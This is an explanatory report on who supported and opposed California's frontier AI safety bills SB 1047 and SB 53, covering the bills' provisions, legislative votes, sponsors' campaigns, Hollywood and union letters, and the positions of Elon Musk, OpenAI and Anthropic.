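# Who Supported and Opposed California's SB 1047 and SB 53

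## What the two bills required and how positions on them are recorded

Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the artificial intelligence (AI) models that rank among the most capable of their time. Both aim at rare disasters, such as those caused by a biological weapon or a crippling cyberattack, rather than at everyday harms like biased hiring software. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, carried both bills through the legislature. SB 1047 passed in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat, vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that relies mostly on transparency.

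The bills divided groups whose members often take the same side, including AI companies, prominent AI researchers, and Democrats in Sacramento and Washington. Many of these people were arguing over particular clauses, and the clauses kept changing, so a statement of support or opposition means little unless the reader knows which version of the bill it addressed.

### From author to governor

Every California bill has an author, the legislator who carries it, and many also have a sponsor. In Sacramento, a sponsor is the person or group that brought the idea or wording to the legislator (Micheli 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*), whereas in Congress the term means the legislator whose name is on the bill. California sponsors usually then campaign for the bill. The label is voluntary. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* counted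 712 sponsored bills in the 2013–14 session, and everyone the reporters interviewed thought the true number was higher.

*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risk; Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group; and Economic Security California, an economic advocacy group. Encode Justice and Economic Security California also sponsored SB 53, but the Secure AI Project, another AI policy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

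The California Senate's *The Legislative Process*, a guide for citizens, describes the route from there. State lawyers draft the bill, and one or more policy committees hear it. A staff consultant writes an analysis for each committee, supporters and opponents testify, and the members vote to pass, amend or defeat the bill. Bills that cost money also go through an appropriations committee. Then the full house votes. An ordinary bill needs 21 of the 40 senators and 41 of the 80 Assembly members. Because these are majorities of the whole membership, abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no.

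The second house repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house has to vote on the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. Two-thirds of each house, 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, can override a veto.

### The two texts side by side

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom with SB 53 as enacted. The text of SB 1047 comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the text of SB 53 comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

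| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Covered models": over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute, or a fine-tune of such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | "Frontier models": over 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning |
| Companies | All developers of covered models; operators of large computing clusters | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue, lighter ones below |
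| Harms | "Critical harm": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own near-autonomous crimes; comparable harms | "Catastrophic risk": death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving such weapons, near-autonomous crimes or cyberattacks, or loss of control |
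| Safety plan | Safety and security protocol before training, with a redacted version public | Public frontier AI framework, plus a transparency report for each new model |
| Conduct | Reasonable care; no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Compliance with the company's own framework; no materially misleading statements |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown requirement | Yes | None |
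| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical-harm risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Top civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
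| CalCompute | Plan for a public computing cluster, if the budget funds it | The same |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion of them. In February 2024 Wiener's office said a model above that threshold would be substantially more powerful than any that then existed. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data.

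SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care is an old legal standard that means taking the precautions a sensible person would take in the same position. The bill gave courts four considerations for judging it, including whether the developer had followed its own protocol and how that protocol compared with those of companies with similar models. Each year, a senior executive would have signed a statement of compliance for the Attorney General, and an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance.

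The shutdown requirement, which many people called a "kill switch", covered only training runs and copies that the developer itself controlled. It therefore did not apply to copies of open-weight models on other people's machines, although anyone can download, run and modify such a model's trained parameters. The duty of reasonable care was broader. It also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and some fine-tuned ones, and the protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with changes that others might make after release. A company planning to publish its weights could therefore satisfy the shutdown requirement and still worry about the duty of care.

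SB 53 instead requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of models that it runs only in-house. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the bill's last policy hearing, calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A developer that follows a modest framework is therefore probably in compliance with SB 53, whereas under SB 1047 the plan's modesty would itself have counted against the company in court.

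The penalties differed just as much. SB 1047 capped the fine for a first serious violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Every covered model had cost more than $100 million by that measure, so the cap started at about $10 million, and for a $1 billion training run it would have been $100 million. These fines applied only to violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and its penalty clause names only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

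Both bills provide that they do not apply wherever federal law preempts (overrides) them. SB 53 also preempts local law by voiding any rule that a California city or county adopts on or after 1 January 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Dates and votes

Two bill-tracking services reproduce the legislature's records. FastDemocracy covers SB 1047 in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and LegiScan covers its successor, SB 53, in *CA SB53* (2025).

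| Step | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 |
| Senate vote | 21 May 2024, 32–1 | 28 May 2025, 37–0 |
| Assembly vote | 28 August 2024, 48–16 | 12 September 2025, 59–7 |
| Senate concurrence | 29 August 2024, 30–9 | 13 September 2025, 29–8 |
| Delivery to the governor | 9 September 2024 | 23 September 2025 |
| Governor's decision | Veto, 29 September 2024 | Signature, 29 September 2025 |

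The Senate passed SB 53 by 29–8. Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to the official copy of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Some secondary accounts mistakenly give 29–8 as the Assembly's vote, or 25 September as the signing date.

By the end of June 2024, SB 1047 had cleared four committees and the Senate floor with only one vote against it. In the Assembly, one member of the judiciary committee then voted no on 2 July, as did three members of the appropriations committee on 15 August and 16 members on the floor, where another 15 did not vote. The 48 Assembly votes in favor were enough to pass the bill but six short of the number needed to override a veto. The 30 Senate votes in favor would have been enough for an override, but neither house held an override vote.

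The Senate voted on two different versions of SB 1047, because the Assembly amended the bill five times between the votes. Lawmakers amended it ten times in all. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzed in April was much stricter than the one Newsom vetoed. It had no $100 million threshold, and it also covered models that matched the performance of very large ones. It would have required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify that judgment under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. In May, critics who said the bill threatened engineers with prison could cite the perjury clause, but amendments in August 2024 removed both that clause and the office.

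SB 53 was amended seven times. In the last round, in September 2025, Wiener gave up a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and accepted a cut in the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Letters, lists and posts

An organization's registered position is the most formal evidence of where it stood. The organization files the position with a legislative committee, usually by letter, and the committee's staff list it in their analysis of the bill. The common positions are support, oppose, and oppose unless amended. An organization that registers the last is telling the bill's author that changes could end its opposition. On SB 53, the Assembly's privacy committee listed three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, as opposed unless amended, separately from the two groups that opposed the bill outright.

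Other committees treat conditional positions differently. The Senate Labor and Public Employment Committee's *Letter Policy* counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition. *Letters of Support and Opposition*, the Senate Environmental Quality Committee's policy, leaves conditional positions off the list. Neither committee heard SB 1047 or SB 53, but comparing lists from different committees can easily make it look as if a group changed its position when it did not. The Senate Appropriations Committee heard both bills, but its fiscal analyses list no positions.

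The lists also become outdated. The privacy committee asks for letters a week before a hearing, according to its *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* page. The last amendments to SB 53 came on 5 September 2025, six days before the hearing, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. At least one Senate committee assumes an old position still stands until the organization sends a new letter.

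Each list is based on letters that give the reasons for the positions. The letters are public records, but the legislature does not post them online, so anyone who wants them has to ask staff for them bill by bill. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news outlet, asked for access to letters as they arrived, and the legislature refused. Jerry Hill, a former Democratic senator, told its reporter that some committee consultants slanted their analyses. In February 2026, two Assembly members introduced bills to put the letters online. One was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee when it heard SB 1047 and SB 53.

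Even with these flaws, a registered position is meaningful evidence. An organization has to settle on a view and put its name to it, and legislators can hold it to that view in later negotiations. Sponsorship is a larger commitment because a sponsor puts staff time and its reputation into the bill for months. Once a bill leaves the legislature, lobbying turns to the governor, and committee lists do not include letters to him. A company that decided its position on SB 1047 in September 2024 may therefore not appear in any analysis of the bill.

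Signing an open letter takes less effort. One person can write the text, hundreds can add their names, and nobody has to sign again when the bill changes. Some of these statements take no position on a bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), for example, opens with a warning about AI's dangers from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, which is good evidence of their worries but not of their views on annual audits. Endorsements in press releases also call for caution. Wiener's announcement of SB 1047 quoted praise from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning. Wiener's office chose the quotations, and both men were praising the bill as introduced, which was amended ten times before the final text.

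A social media post is quick to write and easy to delete. A post by a famous investor or the head of an AI company may reach more people, and sway more legislators, than a trade association's letter. But it doesn't commit anyone else at the company, and readers can seldom tell which version of the bill the writer had read.

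## Safety groups, unions and Hollywood in support of SB 1047

SB 1047's early supporters were AI safety groups, small technology companies and a handful of progressive organizations. Many of its most famous supporters, including the actors' union, Hollywood directors and the National Organization for Women, wrote to Newsom only in September 2024, after the legislature had passed the bill and only his decision remained.

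### Three sponsors with different aims

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In 2023, hundreds of AI experts and industry leaders signed the Center's one-sentence statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its argument for SB 1047, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, the Action Fund cited that statement and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's researchers had written that, for systems more capable than GPT-4 and the version of Claude then available, it was "no longer obvious" that models could not copy themselves or cause a catastrophe.

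Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, made a case to the wider public that could also appeal to groups with no opinion about human extinction. He argued in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that people did not have to find stories of a murderous AI plausible to support the bill. It was enough to worry that a model might help hackers or a foreign state take down critical infrastructure, or help someone design a biological weapon.

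Encode Justice, a group founded by teenagers, stressed that the bill was modest. It wrote to the same committee that the bill would cover no model yet known to the public and that leading companies already followed the practices it would require. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told Fortune's Sharon Goldman that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive, because the group had tried to pick "super-reasonable issues". Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that opponents thought the bill was far from narrow.

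Economic Security California Action was concerned about market power. It told the committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI startup needs. The three companies also owned businesses that competed with or supplied their customers, and could give better terms to the firms they favored. The group wanted cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and charge everyone on the same basis. The April and June versions of SB 1047 contained such a rule.

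### CalCompute as a bargain

The bill's other economic provision was CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Scott Alexander, a supporter of SB 1047 who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the idea to Economic Security California Action, which he describes as a generic progressive nonprofit that wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared. He writes that someone "apparently" made a deal that put the group's wish list in the same bill as the safety movement's. His information came secondhand from anonymous supporters, and he does not name anyone who took part in a negotiation.

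The committee's analysis is consistent with his account. It quotes Economic Security California Action defending the pricing rules, with no mention of weapons or cyberattacks, and the Center for AI Safety writing about catastrophe, with no mention of prices. CalCompute was partly a favor to one partner, but its first task under the April text was research into the safe deployment of large models, so it would also have given computing power to safety researchers outside the large AI companies. Wiener argued that opening AI development to startups, researchers and community groups would help align large systems with what Californians need.

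The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, saw a weakness in the plan for the cluster, which let the state accept private donations. The most likely donors were the companies that the bill would regulate. The institute asked Wiener to limit donors' influence and to prefer public money, an argument about corporate power that Economic Security California Action could also have made.

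CalCompute appealed even to some opponents. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised it in its letter opposing the bill. In August 2024 the group still joined seven other organizations, including the Bay Area Council and the free-market R Street Institute, in asking Newsom for a veto. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* ends with the complaint that the bill would "do nothing to advance California's lead in AI".

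The April version of SB 1047 required the California Department of Technology to create CalCompute, a computing cluster. In June, Wiener agreed to house it in the state's university system, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final bill sent to Newsom provided only for a plan to create it. Economic Security California Action remained a sponsor despite these changes. SB 53 later revived CalCompute and assigned the planning to a consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency.

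### From one labor group to five

The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis listed 41 supporters, including the three sponsors. About a third of the others were AI safety or AI policy organizations, such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and student groups at Harvard and MIT. Many of the rest were startups and small investment firms. The committee's staff wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill, but the only labor organization on their list was a district council of the Iron Workers. Indivisible CA StateStrong, a progressive activist network, was another early supporter from outside the technology world. The actors' union, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the National Organization for Women were not on the list.

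The summary that Assembly staff wrote in June showed little change. They described the supporters as "a variety of advocacy groups" and named only the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit that had been on the April list.

On 29 September, the day of the veto, the sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published a much longer list of supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It includes five labor organizations: SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. It also includes the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation, the parents' group ParentsTogether, more than 180 artists, and startups such as Imbue and Notion. The sponsors wanted to show strength and counted generously,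 including "the California legislature" and people who had only praised the bill. Still, the number of labor organizations had grown from one to five since April.

The campaign peaked in September, while Newsom was still undecided. He told the Los Angeles Times that a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". The sponsors gave supporters a script for calling his office and later reported more than 4,000 calls that month. The Future of Life Institute (2024) paid for a full-page advertisement that urged him to sign the bill to protect both the public and innovation.

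### The letters to Newsom

SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 performers and broadcasters, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. AI was one of the hardest issues in the union's 118-day strike in 2023, which ended with studios agreeing to ask for actors' consent and pay them before making digital replicas of them. Its letter to Newsom began with members' experiences of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, then turned to the bill's subject, preventing large-scale disasters. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024), which published the letter, quotes the union calling the bill "a measured first step".

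Two other bills addressed SAG-AFTRA's concerns more directly than SB 1047, which would not have removed fake videos of actresses or saved actors' jobs. According to the union, AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of them, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. The union had called the pair a legislative priority, and Newsom signed both at its Los Angeles headquarters in mid-September. It had sent its letter asking him to sign SB 1047 the week before, while the two bills it most needed were still on his desk.

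The artists wrote to Newsom on 24 September, after he had signed the replica bills. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) reported that more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians signed the letter, including Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay and Pedro Pascal. SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, also signed. The letter thanked Newsom for the replica bills and acknowledged that SB 1047 would do nothing special for artists, but said the bill was "about protecting everyone". As evidence of the danger, it quoted a statement by about 120 current and former employees of AI companies, which Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) had reported two weeks earlier.

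They also reminded the governor that they were his voters. Hamill, Rhimes and Abrams had backed Newsom when opponents tried to recall him in 2021, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, Garrison Lovely reported in The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. A person in touch with the signers told Lovely that some felt Newsom had "played them" by celebrating the replica bills while preparing to veto the one they considered most important. Others still trusted him to sign it.

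The National Organization for Women (NOW), the country's largest feminist organization, has around 500,000 members. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers AI experts described would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. Like SAG-AFTRA, NOW had campaigned against nonconsensual deepfakes, which fall far below SB 1047's threshold for critical harm. Nunes told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. She was blunter after the veto, accusing the governor in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* of siding with companies that manipulate consumers, and recalling that Congress had missed its chance to regulate social media early. SB 1047 would have done little to prevent the manipulation of consumers.

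Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California, took a view closer to Hendrycks's. It wrote that companies were racing to build the first "independent thinking AI" and that once they succeeded, it would be too late to impose safeguards. Its founder, Valerie McGinty, also cited the harm social media had done to children before lawmakers acted.

ParentsTogether Action (2024), which claims to represent more than three million families, used the same comparison in a letter of 17 September. Its executive director, Ailen Arreaza, wrote that parents were always "playing catch up" and that the bill was a rare chance to get ahead of a threat. She gave Newsom three reasons to sign: safety testing, protection for whistleblowers and public investment in access to AI. The last referred to CalCompute, the economic part of the bill, which still attracted support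 after lawmakers had reduced it to a plan.

SEIU, a union with nearly two million members, and the Latino Community Foundation were perhaps the most politically useful supporters for persuading a Democratic governor. The Verge listed both as supporters but did not quote either on its reasons. The part of SB 1047 most familiar to a union was its ban on retaliation against whistleblowers, although AI developers employ only a tiny part of the workforce. The bill had no rules on layoffs, wages, or the surveillance of workers.

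NAVA Voices' *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress* (2025) reproduces a letter in which members of American civil-society organizations asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data.

### Why groups with other priorities joined

Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, writes that SAG-AFTRA's letter made it sound as if the actors' union feared AI would copy its members' voices and take their jobs, and would therefore support almost any law against AI, however little it had to do with that fear. He is right that the letter relied heavily on concerns about deepfakes, which the bill did not address.

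But the union did not back every bill that restrained AI. Its 2024 legislation tracker listed 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and Lovely reported that SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside its own industry that it had supported. It could have supported many others, since California passed more than 40 AI bills that year, on subjects as varied as self-driving trucks and election misinformation.

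The individual performers are harder to generalize about. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, argued that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and just disliked AI, and that some supported SB 1047 while dismissing the danger it addressed. The comedian Adam Conover partly fits that description. In a video supporting the bill, he called most talk of a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing", but added that the industry's billionaires were causing real risks. The description does not fit Sean Astin, the *Lord of the Rings* actor, who has a master's degree in public administration and sent Newsom a detailed letter arguing that SB 1047 was the only bill aimed at the largest models and computing clusters. Lovely's contact said that many of the signers had read the whole bill and had views on particular clauses. Alexander thought the artists' letter showed more specific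 interest in existential risk than the union's.

Ball attributed the actors' involvement to Encode Justice, which he wrote had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members. On a campaign page called *Help spread the word!*, the bill's sponsors asked creators and influencers to post short videos and bring in others, and offered them talking points or a draft script. A second page, *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, gave supporters a sample tweet and a sample message for the governor, and invited organizations to sign a joint letter. The sponsors left supporters to write their own personal letters, reasoning that these work best when each is different. When Newsom vetoed the bill, the sponsors offered reporters interviews with Astin, Mark Ruffalo and three other performers through an email address at the Center for AI Safety.

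Some of the letters make their case in similar ways. The sample message on the campaign page praises Newsom for leading the nation on climate change and marriage equality, then asks him to do the same on AI. ParentsTogether Action made the same request after praising him for gun laws and clean energy, and NOW did so after praising him for reproductive rights and equal pay. Hendrycks compared the bill to the tailpipe-emissions law that Governor Pat Brown signed in 1966. The similarity may come from the sponsors' talking points, or this may just be how people write to governors. The similar comparisons to social media are equally hard to interpret, since parents' and women's groups had been angry about social media for years before anyone drafted SB 1047.

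There is little evidence about whether the campaign itself produced the artists' letter. Lovely reported that one of the signers wrote it, but his source was the same anonymous person in contact with the celebrities. Lovely was also not neutral on this subject. Alexander, who knows him, identifies him as a committed socialist and a member of the effective altruism movement, which had close ties to some of the bill's backers.

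Organizing of this kind probably explains why so many letters reached Newsom in the same few weeks. Distrust of the companies seems to better explain why groups with crowded agendas agreed to write them, because it is what the supporters had most in common. McGinty contrasted experts who cared about the public's wellbeing with "Big Tech executives skimping on AI safety". The director Adam McKay asked Newsom to show that he would not cave to the same companies, and Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the industry's wealth. A person can distrust the companies without a settled opinion on whether AI might kill everyone. That distrust also suited a bill that left detailed safety measures to the companies but gave the state a way to punish them.

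### The charge that effective altruists bought the support

Some opponents saw the bill's supporters as a single funding network tied to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them rank an AI catastrophe among the world's most serious problems. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with ties to the movement, funded the Center for AI Safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded other organizations that backed the bill. Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a post listing supporters with such connections.

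Critics also attacked Hendrycks personally for owning part of Gray Swan, an AI safety company, while he lobbied for safety rules. He gave up the stake. Alexander at first said Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity, then corrected himself. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down.

Supporters mainly answered critics by pointing to what the bill required. Hendrycks said that most AI companies were already doing safety tests under President Biden's 2023 executive order, and that SB 1047 would put the practice into a law that a later president could not simply cancel. He thought venture capitalists would have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". Wiener called SB 1047 a light-touch safety bill and pointed to the changes he had made at critics' request.

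Tan had a point about the early coalition. One sponsor depended partly on Open Philanthropy's money, and many groups on the April list worked mainly on AI safety, so their support was weak evidence of broad public demand. But that list also included the Iron Workers and Indivisible, and one of the three sponsors was an economic-justice group that Alexander jokingly describes as not "part of our conspiracy". Tan made his remark by mid-July, about two months before SAG-AFTRA, NOW and the artists wrote to Newsom. Extending the charge to them would require some evidence that the movement's money had bought their support. Ball had strong reason to mention any such evidence, but he wrote only about recruitment.

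Donors who worried about AI catastrophe probably did help pay for the staff and advertising that brought other groups in, which is a weaker version of the charge. Advocacy campaigns normally work this way, and the bill's opponents were campaigning too. The Chamber of Progress, for example, released an AI-generated rock song that called for a veto.

After the veto, the safety movement debated whether to keep its new allies. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host with the effective-altruist group 80,000 Hours, asked whether it should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that would also cover the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball warned that this would turn AI safety into just another left-wing cause. Alexander was more open to the idea. He wrote that socialists had long suspected people like him of being stooges for the technology companies, and that the fight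 over SB 1047 had given them a reason to reconsider.

Unions have since put most of their effort into their own bills. Around Labor Day 2026, union leaders in San Francisco pressed Newsom to sign nine bills on AI in the workplace. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* links the bills to fears of job losses, surveillance and decisions made by algorithms. In February, the California Federation of Labor Unions, which had supported SB 1047, had gathered union leaders in Sacramento to warn him that their support for a presidential run in 2028 would depend on his protecting jobs from AI. The federation's publicity for the event is quoted in CalMatters' *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance* (2026). In it, the federation called AI "the biggest existential threat facing working Americans today", referring to the threat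 to their jobs.

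## How Elon Musk and the AI companies divided over SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to the companies building frontier models, but to hardly any of the unions, artists and campaigners who backed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for a long list of changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the amended bill was probably worth having. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, went a little further and said California should probably pass the bill.

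### Elon Musk's post

Musk backed SB 1047 in a post on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted. He called the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people. Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (2024) that Musk also said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, because governments regulate any other potentially dangerous product.

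The 20-year figure is Musk's own, but part of his record is easy to check. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the letter at length in its analysis of SB 1047. Musk also founded xAI in 2023. According to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*, he continued his own AI work after calling for the pause, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals had.

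SB 1047 would probably have applied to xAI before long. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 used only about a tenth of the threshold computing power. But xAI had just opened a supercomputing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, and the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its computers were. Once xAI trained a model above the thresholds, it would have had the same duties as OpenAI, including the yearly audit.

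Musk also had a quarrel with OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015. He later fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and sued the company twice. OpenAI had come out against the bill five days before his post, so supporting it let him look more responsible than OpenAI. But the bill would have been a poor way to harm OpenAI, because it would have imposed the same rules on xAI, which would have had more work to do if it really did have fewer safeguards.

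A more cynical explanation is that Musk expected the bill to fail and wanted credit for supporting it. Newsom had warned an audience in May against overregulating AI, so a veto was easy to imagine, and a post committed Musk to very little. But he posted while Assembly members were still deciding how to vote, when his support might have helped pass a law that would bind him. Two weeks later, Rob Keele, head of legal at Musk's company xAI, also signed a statement backing the bill, Axios reported.

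Musk called for AI regulation before SB 1047, which is some evidence of conviction. But the pause he wanted in 2023 would also have held OpenAI back while xAI got started. He probably did believe in the bill, though only mildly, as his wording suggests, and his quarrel with OpenAI may have made him happier to say so.

### Anthropic's list of amendments

On 23 July, a month before Musk's post, the San Francisco company Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "Support if amended". The company wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form", but promised to support the bill if lawmakers made every change it listed. It said it might or might not support the bill if they made only some.

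Hank Dempsey, who signed the letter as Anthropic's state and local policy lead, agreed with Wiener about the danger. He wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation should provide those incentives. He wanted to keep the bill's "safety core," by which he meant that frontier developers should have a safety plan, tell the public the truth about it, and have a reason to make it work.

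Dempsey mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The July text let the state sue for large penalties if a company's safety plan fell short of the bill's standards. He thought nobody yet knew enough to set such standards. Anthropic's own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first in the industry and less than a year old. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might choose the wrong precautions and make everyone follow them.

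Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would write and publish whatever plan it thought best. Before a disaster, the state could act only if a company had no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a disaster, a company would share the liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else had used the model to cause it. Dempsey accepted that no court would treat a laptop manufacturer this way after a terrorist attack. But a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent such misuse, whereas AI developers can train a model to refuse, so he argued that they have a duty to try.

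Deterrence is weaker when the harm is this large, because the penalty comes after the deaths and the damage may be more than the company can pay. Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophes dealt with only part of the problem, since it required someone to see the catastrophe coming.

Wiener was ready to compromise on some of this. In July he told an audience at Y Combinator that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). On 15 August the Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that Wiener said "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, 2024). The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

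| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Yes |
| Count the quality of a company's safety plan when judging "reasonable care" | Yes; "reasonable care" also replaced "reasonable assurance" as the main standard |
| Drop the rule on uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Yes |
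| Limit enforcement before harm to missing, ignored or misrepresented plans and imminent catastrophes | Partly; fines required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could seek court orders earlier |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly; $10 million, with no percentage |
| Drop customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | No |
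| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Protect only employees as whistleblowers, and only for reports about the safety plan | No; some contractors and advisers kept protection |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was important despite the similar wording, because it shifted the developer's obligation from the result to its conduct. The June version required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Under reasonable care, a developer that had taken sensible precautions would have had a defense even if its model turned out to be dangerous. Axios described reasonable care as the lower standard.

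Lawmakers kept or strengthened some provisions. The June version would have required third-party audits from 2028, and the final version moved the date up to 2026, although companies would not have had to follow the auditors' recommendations. Lawmakers also kept the supervisory Board of Frontier Models, despite removing the division beneath it. The board had five seats in the June text and nine in the final bill, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024).

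### A favorable letter, but no endorsement

On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom (Anthropic, 2024). He placed the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He wrote that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. He expected the burden on companies like his to be manageable, and thought that serious misuse of AI might be as little as one to three years away.

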